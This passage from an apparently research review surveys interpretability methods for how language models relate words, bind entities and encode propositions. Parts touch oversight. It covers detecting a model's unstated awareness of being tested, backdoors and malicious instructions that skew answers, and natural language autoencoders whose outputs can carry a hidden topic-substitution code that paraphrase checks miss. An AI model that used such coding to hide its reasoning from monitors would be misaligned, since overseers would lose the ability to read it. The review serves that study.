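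In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads matched a "correct answer" feature at the tokens for 1945. The team tested this by suppressing the feature there and adding it to the tokens of a wrong option. They couldn't work out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid most of the inputs from other tokens.

The example closest to a relationship within a sentence is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says "red". The team found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they don't. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the question. In both cases the later features got strong input from fairly similar features at "banana", but different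 heads carried it, so a graph with frozen attention showed no obvious reason for the opposite answers.

Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention. The same heads also seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

This is good evidence that a head can test whether features at two tokens are compatible. Such a test doesn't record which role each word plays, since "dog" is compatible with "chased" whether the dog is chasing or being chased. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one commercial model, and the researchers chose those prompts because attention seemed to matter in them.

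### How far the explanations generalise

Two papers from 2026 build on this work. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining the same kinds of heads on a broad sample of text. They returned to a head from the multiple-choice study and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. The head seemed to do something more general, matching content the model had marked as relevant with features indicating that the model is about to produce it. They think this is probably one behaviour, but don't have a description precise enough to test.

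Another head shows why explanations of single examples can mislead. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. The pairs of features suggest that it should do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the team tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the individual explanations had not predicted.

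The most useful case for sentences involves countries and cities. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one isn't. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any other city in 98% of the sentences, compared with about 20% if it had ignored the relationship. The head's query for a country tended to point away from its keys for that country's cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, while the similarity to its keys for other cities was close to zero.

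On ordinary text, the pattern was harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The team found that an earlier head had copied features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the 51 other African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27. So two units can be related even when the words at their positions have no visible connection.

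In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small sets of directions in which queries and keys must align to produce a high attention score, rather than listing thousands of pairs. They found interpretable sets for categories of meaning and for binding in large language models, so the method may be useful for studying roles.

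### A garden-path sentence

The most detailed study of influence within ambiguous sentences, by Hanna and Mueller in December 2024, is older than all of these. They looked for the features that make Pythia-70m favour one reading of "After the politician signed the bill". They measured this preference as the probability of a comma, which makes the bill the thing signed, minus the probability of "was". They also studied openings such as "The guitarist knew the song", where the song may be what the guitarist knew or the subject of a clause such as "the song was too long".

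The study began with 24 sentences of each kind, plus 24 of a third kind that the researchers dropped because the model gave little probability to either continuation. They first tested the model on unambiguous versions. With "rejected" instead of "signed", the bill has to be the object of the verb, and with "arrived" it can't be. The model's probabilities moved in the right direction in both cases.

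To find the features responsible, they estimated each one's effect with a version of Integrated Gradients. They kept the features with the largest estimated effects, 65 for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences, and labelled them by hand because language models were poor at labelling grammatical features. Most were in the embeddings or the first two layers and responded to a single word. Higher layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. One feature was active wherever a subordinate clause could have ended. This separates the two readings because the clause ends at "bill" in one and at "signed" in the other.

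Some features were influential for no apparent grammatical reason. One responded only to "the", which appears in both readings. The model seems to combine grammatical information with cues that merely tend to occur in one kind of sentence.

The researchers then changed the grammatical features to see whether the model's preference would change too. In the politician sentences, they set the subject features to 2.0 at "bill" and the object features to zero, and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" to "signed". The model's preference switched from the comma to "was". The opposite kind of change made it treat the song as the object of "knew". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

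This is strong evidence that the features influence how the sentence continues. The random features are a weak control, though, because most features in any dictionary have nothing to do with commas or verbs. A value of 2.0 is also high, since the features for each reading had average activations of between 0.27 and 0.41. More convincing support comes from a separate set of classifiers trained to predict the grammatical relation between two words from the model's activations. The classifiers also gave some probability to both readings, and the same features were responsible for their predictions.

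The selected features don't fully account for either kind of sentence. Their faithfulness was 0.20 for the guitarist sentences, so they reproduced a fifth of the model's preference. For the politician sentences it was 3.48, so they produced a preference about three and a half times as strong as the model's, presumably because the missing features push the other way. A faithfulness close to 1 would have required many hundreds of features. The researchers also didn't test the edges, so they can't say whether a later feature needs two earlier ones together or responds to either alone.

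### After the sentence is resolved

People who misread a sentence at first often keep part of the wrong reading. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was given chicken smiled, many people still say that the boy fed the chicken. Hanna and Mueller asked what a model does once the rest of a sentence has ruled out one reading. It might repair its first analysis using the subject and object features it has already computed, or it might ignore those features and reanalyse the sentence from the words.

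They asked yes-or-no questions about complete sentences. Pythia scored 50%, the same as guessing, so they used Gemma-2-2b, which answered 83.3% of questions correctly for the guitarist type and 70.9% for the politician type. They then compared the features that mattered most for the answers with those that had mattered when Gemma predicted the next word. The overlap, measured like the Jaccard score, was 0% for one type and 0.2% for the other. Changing the original subject and object features also had little effect on accuracy.

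This counts against repair, but the researchers also found no new grammatical features that would indicate reanalysis. Many of the important features simply made "Yes" more likely, including some that were active on phrases such as "Of course".

The lack of overlap is less surprising than it sounds. The measure was the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", which picks up any feature that encourages agreement, whatever the question. Comparing questions with opposite answers about the same sentence would cancel out much of this tendency and might reveal the features that distinguish the readings. The interventions are better evidence, but features outside the groups they changed could still contain the information, because those groups came from an incomplete circuit.

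These results suggest that a researcher studying "The old man the boat" would have to find a verb feature at the fourth or fifth token and also check whether the model uses that feature when it answers a question about who is crewing the boat.

### Graphs between turns

Token-level graphs become unmanageable for long texts. A conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, analysed at 4 layers with 128 active features each, gives 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 candidate nodes. Der and colleagues use their turn-averaged features to reduce this to 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120. Because the average turn has 25 tokens, the graph has 25 times fewer nodes and roughly 25² = 625 times fewer possible edges.

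The weight of an edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in the same turn or a later one is

W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) Σₜ αₜ (d · gₜ)

The sum runs over the |T_A| tokens of A's turn. A's activation at token t is αₜ, and its direction is the unit vector d. The gradient gₜ is the rate at which B's input, averaged over B's turn, would change if the residual stream at token t changed, so d · gₜ is the effect on that average of adding one unit of A at token t.

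For a turn-averaged feature, α is the same at every token. Suppose a turn has two tokens, feature A has a value of 3, and its effects per unit are 0.2 and 0.4. The average effect per unit is 0.3, so the weight is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A per-token feature with activations of 6 and 0 has the same average of 3, but its weight is (6 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.4)/2 = 0.6, because it is active only at the token where its effect per unit is smaller. The turn-level graph doesn't show this difference.

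### Twelve instructions and a failing conversation

To test whether these graphs can be used to find the relevant part of a text, Der and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct 12 paragraphs of instructions, each on a different subject, and treated each paragraph as a turn. They asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For example, a multiplication problem targets the instruction to show all working in mathematics. They measured the target paragraph's share of the influence from the instructions and compared it with that paragraph's share for a neutral request. The first column of figures below is for turn-averaged features, and the changes are in percentage points.

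| Target paragraph | Share with neutral request | Change, turn-averaged | Change, per-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and maker | 20.2% | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Crisis hotline | 6.2% | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | 6.2% | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Politics | 8.5% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Knowledge cutoff | 5.1% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Cooking | 9.1% | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Poetry | 4.4% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Marine biology | 13.8% | +0.3 | +0.4 |

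The target's share rose every time, including with the nested features, where it rose by 0.4 to 1.9 points. If each change were equally likely to go up or down, all eight would go up by chance about once in 256 attempts. But the changes are small compared with the differences between paragraphs. The mathematics paragraph rises only from 6.2% to 7.0%, while the paragraph with the model's name starts at 20.2%. Someone who chose the paragraph with the largest share would probably be wrong for most of the questions.

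The table also doesn't show how the other 11 paragraphs changed. A multiplication problem might raise another paragraph's share more than the mathematics paragraph's share. Deleting each paragraph in turn and recording how the answer changes would give an independent ranking to compare with the graph.

The second case is a real conversation of 14 turns, in which the model first refuses a request, then complies, and then produces repetitive text. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, and the researchers then selected a small part by hand. That part linked a feature for repetitive output to one for attempts to override safety rules, and linked this second feature to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With per-token features, the same search led to labels such as "chemical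 compound names" and "JSON", which didn't explain anything.

The turn-level account is much easier to read, but it covers only one conversation, and the researchers chose the edges by hand. To test the causal explanation, they would have to rerun this conversation with the feature for attempts to override safety rules suppressed and see whether the repetition stopped.

### Do turn-level edges predict interventions?

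Der and colleagues did test edges on a larger scale, using 300 other conversations with two, four or six turns and the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. With three types of features, this gave 36,000 interventions (300 × 40 × 3). In each one, they added one unit of the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured how much the target's input changed.

The direction of the change matched the sign of the edge in at least 95% of cases in every graph. The size of the change matched the size of the edge less well. Per-token features gave the best rank correlation and nested features the best linear correlation, while turn-averaged features were weaker on both. The correlations also fell as conversations got longer. The researchers attribute the weaker turn-averaged results to detail lost in averaging, and the decline with length to effects that a linear estimate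 misses.

Part of the mismatch may come from the test. An edge weight includes the source's activation, but the intervention adds the same amount of every feature. Suppose two features in the same turn have the same effect per unit, and their activations are 2 and 6. Their edge weights differ by a factor of three, yet the interventions have the same effect. Even perfectly accurate edges would therefore not give a perfect correlation. Scaling each intervention by the feature's activation would be a fairer test and might change the ranking of the three types. The researchers chose only the strongest edges, so the test doesn't show how reliable the weaker ones are.

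The nested features had the highest completeness and replacement scores, and turn-averaged features had the lowest. Replacement is the share of paths from the input to the output that avoid error nodes. An analyst could start with turn-averaged features for a readable overview, but should therefore check any important edge with nested or per-token features.

None of these graphs break attention scores into pairs of features. They can suggest that a feature in the second turn influenced one in the tenth, but they don't show why the model attended to the second turn.

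### One sentence's effect on later sentences

Another approach measures how whole sentences affect each other, without looking at units. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 20 solutions to difficult maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each.

To measure a sentence's effect, they restart the solution 100 times just after the sentence, and 100 times just before it so that the model writes something else in its place. They discard replacements that mean much the same as the original. The effect of sentence S on a later sentence F is

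P(F appears after S) − P(F appears after a different sentence)

If F, or something close to it in meaning, appears in 70% of the runs with S and in 25% of the runs with a different sentence, the effect of S on F is 0.45. The same runs show how much S changes the final answer. Sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step had larger effects on the answer than sentences that carry out calculations.

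Resampling measures the total effect, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. To get closer to the direct effect, Bogdan and colleagues block attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measure how much the model's predictions change at each later token. They then average these changes over the tokens in each later sentence.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first settles on 20, but the correct answer is 19. Resampling identified sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal, as the turning point. Blocking attention showed a link from sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its answer of 20, to sentence 43, where it notices the conflict with 19. It also showed a link from sentence 43 to sentence 65, where the model returns to the conflict just before explaining it.

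The two methods agreed only modestly. Their rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, but it averaged 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since one method measures total effects and the other aims to measure direct ones. Both can miss redundant information, for example when two sentences state the same result. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training.

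The sentence-level results don't identify the neurons or features involved. The link from sentence 12 to sentence 43 could depend on a feature for the number 20, a feature for doubt, or many small contributions from both. The study did identify attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which would be a good place to look. A researcher could choose a pair of strongly linked sentences, draw an attribution graph for just those two, and break these heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Suppressing the features that contribute most should then weaken the link about as much as blocking attention to the whole earlier sentence. If it doesn't, the later sentence also depends on something other than those features.

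## Testing whether the model records who did what to whom

An attribution graph for "The dog chased the cat" could contain the same dog, chasing and cat features as a graph for "The cat chased the dog", so a list of these features wouldn't show who did the chasing. A model can distinguish the two sentences only if some activation depends on a noun's role as well as on the concept. The dog feature might have a higher value when the dog is the agent, another feature might mark agents of any kind, or the role might be encoded in a direction that the feature dictionary doesn't cover. All three are possible because attention lets the activation at one word depend on earlier words, but only experiments can show whether a model uses any of them.

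### Where a role could be stored

"The dog chased the cat" and "The dog was chased by the cat" begin with the same two tokens, so the model's activations at those tokens are identical, as they were for "The old man". Only later activations, at the verb, the second noun or the full stop, can record whether the dog is chasing or being chased.

The model might also answer correctly without having recorded who did what to whom. If later tokens preserve the words and their order, as McCoy and colleagues found at the full stop, the model might not work out the agent until it reads a question about it. A correct answer to "Who did the chasing?" shows that the model can work out the agent, but not that it had done so before the question.

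Denning and colleagues looked directly for agent and patient roles in four models. The similarity between two sentences' activations reflected their grammatical structure, but not whether the agent and patient were the same or reversed. The team found little role information in any subset of a layer's units, although some attention heads tracked roles independently of syntax. Researchers who examine only stored activations could therefore miss role information in the attention heads, which move information between words.

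Most other experiments on binding use an easier case, in which the model has to remember who lives where or who likes what.

### Making two people swap countries

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and recall that its capital is Bangkok.

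They proposed that the model tags each pair of a name and a country with a binding vector. The activation at either word is then roughly the sum of a vector for that word and the pair's binding vector. To answer a question about Bob's country, the model selects the country whose binding vector matches Bob's.

They tested this by swapping the tags while leaving the words alone:

1. They ran the model on 500 samples with varied names and countries, and averaged the activation at the second country minus the activation at the first. The countries themselves average out, which leaves the difference between the two binding vectors.
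2. In a new prompt, they added this difference at the first country and subtracted it at the second.
3. They asked where each person lives.

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first two identify the country, and the third is the tag. France in the first pair is (1, 0, 0) and Thailand in the second is (0, 1, 2), so the difference between the tags is (0, 0, 2). After the swap, France is (1, 0, 2) and Thailand is (0, 1, 0). Thailand now has Alice's tag, so the model should say that she lives in Bangkok.

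The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta, gave answers that matched the original pairs.

| Question about | No change | Countries' tags swapped | Names' tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last column is the most convincing because the second swap cancels the first. If the swaps merely damaged the activations, doing both should make the results worse. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

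The tags also seem fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in prompts with three pairs, where guessing is right a third of the time, with tags from a different task. Accuracy was 0.80 with tags from prompts about favourite foods and 0.71 with tags from prompts about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 with the task's own tags. However, on multiple-choice questions, another model stored the option and its letter together at the end of the option, without a separate tag.

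### Assembling statements from activations

Researchers had already looked for whole statements in activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested whether the activations of two older models, BART and T5, contained facts such as the colour and amount of liquid in a beaker. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built on the binding vectors to assemble such statements from parts.

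The texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Four simple classifiers, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods, take the activation at each token as input. Each returns the best-matching word, or nothing if no match is strong enough. The method then attaches each country, job and food to the name with the highest "binding similarity" to it. If the activation at "Laos" has a similarity of 3.1 with "Alice" and 0.4 with "Bob", the output is LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

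To find out which directions matter for binding, Feng and colleagues first moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then considered small changes, x at the name and y at the country, with opposite changes to the other pair. Up to a scaling factor, the probability of the right answer is roughly

F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

H is a table of the second derivatives of F. Each entry shows how much the probability rises when one direction at the name and one direction at the country change together. Most combinations have no effect, and the few that restore the right answer define the binding similarity.

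The team trained the classifiers on simple template sentences and tested the method on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored the decoded statements by their Jaccard overlap with the true ones, which is the number of statements in both sets divided by the number in either. If there are six true statements and the method attaches one food to the wrong person, the sets share five of seven distinct statements, for a score of 0.71. The scores were within 10% of those from prompting the model directly. When a malicious instruction, a backdoor or gender bias led the model to answer wrongly, the decoded statements were more accurate than its answers.

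This improves on a list of concepts, because the same four words can produce two different sets of statements. But the method doesn't use the verb. It pairs every country with "lives in", so a text in which Alice fled Laos would presumably still produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos). It also can't represent a dog chasing a cat, since both nouns would belong to the same category. Feng and colleagues leave roles, and situations that change over time, to future work.

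*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts about the changing contents of seven boxes. Classifiers applied to Llama-3.1-70B's final token found no consistent record of what all the boxes contained. The classifiers may have missed information stored in a form they can't detect, but the result is another reason not to expect the last token to contain everything the text has established.

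### When position stops working

Two or three pairs are easy to tell apart by order, because a label like "the second pair" is enough to identify one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on longer lists of up to 20 groups of words.

In a short version of their design, the researchers give the model the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and ask what Tim loves. They then replace the activation at the last token with one from a second prompt, where the text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and the question is what Ann loves. The model's new answer shows what information the replacement activation contained.

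| What the activation contains | How the model uses it in the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the pair | Finds the second pair | Jam |
| The name in the question ("lexical") | Finds Ann's pair | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer ("reflexive") | Finds the word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Answers its original question | Tea |

With 20 groups, position accounted for the model's answers well at the beginning and end of the list, but for only about 20% of them in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring groups, as if the model represented position only approximately.

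The other two mechanisms compensate, and their importance depends on where the answer is in its group. If the answer comes last, as in "What does Tim love?", its activation can include information about Tim, and the model relies mostly on the lexical mechanism. If the answer comes first, as in "Who loves tea?", the activation at "Tim" can't include information about tea, which comes later, so the model relies more on a pointer to the answer.

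The transplanted activation could contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the first prompt. Transplanting the activation didn't make the model say "cod", but doing the same one layer later did. This suggests that the activation first contains a pointer and then the word.

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula that adds points for each possible answer. Position gives the most points to one group and fewer to its neighbours, while the other mechanisms each give points to a single group. For instance, position might give jam 2 points, ale and pie 1 each, and tea 0.1. If the lexical mechanism adds 1.5 to ale and the pointer adds 2.5 to pie, the totals are 3.5 for pie, 2.5 for ale, 2 for jam and 0.1 for tea. Softmax then gives pie a probability of 62%.

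On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real probabilities in Gemma-2-2b. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every group the same probability. This comparison understates how useful position is, because a version that used position alone but let it spread to neighbouring groups scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The 0.95 is the similarity between averages over many prompts, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

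Adding up to 500 tokens of filler between groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made position information less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no usable position information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. An analyst who tests binding on two short sentences could therefore find a mechanism that hardly works in a long document.

Feng and Steinhardt found earlier that changing the apparent token positions of names and countries had little effect on the answers. The two results are compatible because "position" here means a pair's place in the order of pairs, which the model can store in the activation itself.

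### Testing roles with the same method

In all these tasks, a word's type determines its role. Ann can't be a food and pie can't be a person, so the model only has to record which words go together. Even a version with three connected items used a name, a country and a hobby. In "The dog chased the cat", either animal could do the chasing. A tag for the clause would presumably be the same on both nouns, so the model would need something more to distinguish the agent from the patient.

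Researchers could look for this record by adapting the swap experiment. They would compare the model's activations at the last noun in many sentences such as "The cat was chased by the dog", where it is the agent, and "The cat chased the dog", where it is the patient. The average difference, r, might mark agents, but it might just reflect the word "by". To find out, they could subtract r at "dog" in "The cat that the dog chased ran away", where the dog is the agent without a "by". The model should then become more likely to answer "the cat" when asked who did the chasing if r marks agents, but its answer shouldn't change if r reflects "by".

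The test should use new nouns and verbs, with random vectors of the same length as a control. A failure wouldn't prove that the model has no record of roles, because the model could still work out the answer from other tokens.

### Why concepts may not be enough

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to recover propositions, which can be true or false, as well as the concepts that make them up. For example, if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might represent an instruction to kill people or an instruction not to. Knowing that both concepts are active isn't enough to tell which.

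They also need the system's attitude to a proposition. A model that believes banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal, even though the proposition is the same. As a long-term aim, Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which is keeping a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

A dictionary of features with concept labels only partly meets this standard. A sparse autoencoder could in principle learn a feature for a whole proposition, and some of Der and colleagues' labels, such as the one about confidently stating incorrect facts, come close. But Zhang and McCoy's objection to a separate concept for every word and role applies even more strongly to propositions, since 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs allow 100 million statements of the form "the dog chased the cat". A dictionary would need to represent the parts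 of a proposition and how they combine. The propositional probes do combine parts, but they don't identify attitudes, such as whether the model treats "Greg is a nurse" as a fact, a supposition or somebody else's claim.

One objection is that language models may not have minds, in which case they can't believe or want anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by using a broader notion that applies even to a thermostat, which can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. This notion also covers map-like representations, which aren't built like sentences. He accepts that belief and desire may be too crude for AI systems and that researchers may have to replace them with more precise categories.

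This broad definition makes the programme easier to defend, but success would reveal less about a model's internal structure. A thermostat can represent the temperature with a single quantity, so describing its state with a sentence doesn't show that it has separate parts for the subject and the predicate.

### Can features have meanings one at a time?

Assembling a proposition from features assumes that each feature has its own meaning. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, examines holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. This view casts doubt on the assumption. Language models seem to fit holism because they represent words as points in a space where similar meanings are close together. Rotating the whole space would change the coordinates of "king" but not its distances to other words, so the relations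 seem to matter more than the coordinates.

Autoencoder features suggest instead that the meaning of "king" is a combination of parts such as masculine, royal and leader. If these parts have fixed meanings, the relations between words would follow from them. After looking more closely at what features are, Grindrod argues that holism survives this challenge, provided that features are countable.

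The argument is about how words get their meanings, so it can't show how a particular model stores a sentence. But it suggests that researchers shouldn't treat a feature's label as a complete definition. Tigges and colleagues reached a similar practical conclusion when they used the other neurons in a subcircuit to distinguish a neuron's modes.

### From an activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write about an activation in ordinary language, rather than assembling a statement from features. Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in place of a token and writes several short passages about it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original vector from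 those passages alone.

At first, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received such a vector as input. The researchers therefore first train both parts on examples written by another Claude model, which reads a text up to some token and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for text that allows an accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of that text.

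The score compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error of the average)

If the errors are 0.12 and 0.40, the score is 0.7. The initial training gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The texts also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what information the activation should contain, though some of the gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five, so the results are mainly useful for comparing versions of the method.

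Some of the best evidence for the method comes from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and later found such examples. So the method can help researchers find real problems, but the verbalizer can mention Russian by detecting that concept alone, so this case doesn't show that the model records who did what to whom.

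### Do the texts capture propositions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbalizer could detect when Opus 4.6 represents the proposition "I am being tested" without writing it down. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the verbalizer's text for any of them referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model's responses never mentioned a test. It flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test.

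This is good evidence that the activations contain something about testing, but weaker evidence that they represent the proposition that the model is being tested, because a general concept of evaluation could produce the same pattern. A harder test would compare conversations where the model is being tested with ones where it is helping someone else design a test. In both coding sessions that the method flagged, the model was helping someone else design a test.

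A steering experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, under a system prompt that described a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They edited the verbalizer's text so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Odd answers were more common when they added the difference between these vectors to the model's activation than when they added a random vector. But the model's behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the experiment appears not to replicate on the public version of the model.

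The experiment also lacks the most important control for binding, an edit in which odd numbers are penalised instead of even ones. The original edit might add a general idea of punishment that makes the model more obedient to the user. If the activation records which numbers the penalty applies to, only the edit about even numbers should make odd answers more common.

### Invented details

The verbalizer makes false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable.

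Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried using the reconstructor to separate true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. This is a problem for studying roles, because who chased whom is the kind of detail the verbalizer often gets wrong even when it gets the theme right.

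The researchers also tested whether the verbalizer's wording contains a hidden code. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to depend on the exact words.

A different kind of code, in which one topic stands for another, would pass these tests. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a summer 2026 Alignment Forum post, describes versions for Qwen2.5-7B whose training began with deliberately bad examples, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. After training, 99.3% of the statements from one such version were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a version that began with sensible examples. The reconstructor may have learned that "dogs" stands for baking, and a French translation would preserve that code. Even for the version that began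 with sensible examples, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

These results come from a model with 7 billion parameters and may not apply to larger ones. They do show that accurate reconstruction does not establish that the words have their normal meanings. The content of the texts depends heavily on the examples the verbalizer starts with.

### A sentence doesn't show that the model stores one

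A sentence from the verbalizer may not have been in the activation, although Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. The verbalizer is a language model, so it would write sentences whatever the activation contained. If the activation recorded only a dog, a cat and chasing, the verbalizer could still write "a dog is chasing a cat", because dogs usually do the chasing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain.

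The propositional probes are simpler, but the method also determines the form of their output. The procedure attaches every country to a name, so it would produce well-formed statements even if the binding similarities were random. With two people, about half of those statements would be true, so only accuracy above that level is evidence that the activations record which person goes with which country.

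To test the verbalizer on roles, the researchers would need sentences whose content gives no hint of the answer. For each pair of animals and each verb, they would include one sentence with each animal as the agent, so that always guessing the more likely agent would be right only half the time. They would also include passive sentences, in case the verbalizer treats the first noun as the agent.

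Another test uses the reconstructor and doesn't depend on what the verbalizer writes. For the activation at the full stop of "The cat was chased by the dog", the researchers would give the reconstructor two descriptions, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", and check which produces a vector closer to that activation. If the correct description consistently produces the closer vector across new nouns and verbs, for active and passive sentences alike, the activation contains information about who did what to whom. That information could still be spread across many units in a form that looks nothing like a sentence.

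## Checking that a relationship is real

An analyst who finds two units that seem related should run the easiest checks first. Statistical corrections and a second corpus need only more text. Testing matched sentences requires writing some, and ablation requires changing the model while it runs.

### Too many pairs

A dictionary of 16,384 features contains 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 = 134,209,536 pairs. Suppose an analyst accepts every pair with a p-value below 0.001, meaning that independent features would show such a strong association less than once in 1,000 tries. Even if none of the features were related, about 134,000 pairs would pass by chance.

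Testing on held-out data removes most of the pairs that passed the threshold by chance. The analyst selects pairs on one set of documents and tests only those pairs on another. If all 134,000 selected pairs were false, about 134 would pass the same threshold again. Each document should go entirely into one set, because two halves of the same article share names and phrases. The analyst also has to choose the threshold, layer and pooling rule before looking at the second set.

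False-discovery control limits the expected share of false pairs among those the analyst accepts. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst chooses a tolerable share q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k pairs. Suppose 200,000 pairs have p-values below 0.0001. Chance alone would produce about 13,400 such pairs, nearly 7% of the 200,000, so they all pass at q = 0.1. If only 15,000 pairs had p-values below 0.0001, chance could account for about 89% of them, and the procedure wouldn't accept them all.

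The standard guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, and tests of pairs that share a unit are dependent. A rough check is to shuffle each unit's values across sentences, repeat the search and count how many pairs pass.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used both protections when looking for features related to a task. They selected features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of changing them on 1,755 other prompts.

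*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method that also accounts for correlations among features. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70m and built a synthetic "knockoff" of each. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but no connection of its own to the label, which was whether a film review was positive. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier on all the features and knockoffs, and scored each feature by the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

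A useless feature is as likely to score −0.3 as 0.3, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. At q = 0.1, the method kept 129 features, so at most 11 others had equally large negative scores. A feature can fail a strict test and still be relevant, though the paper concludes that the other 75% of features don't carry relevant information. The guarantee also depends on treating feature values as normally distributed, but sparse features are often exactly zero.

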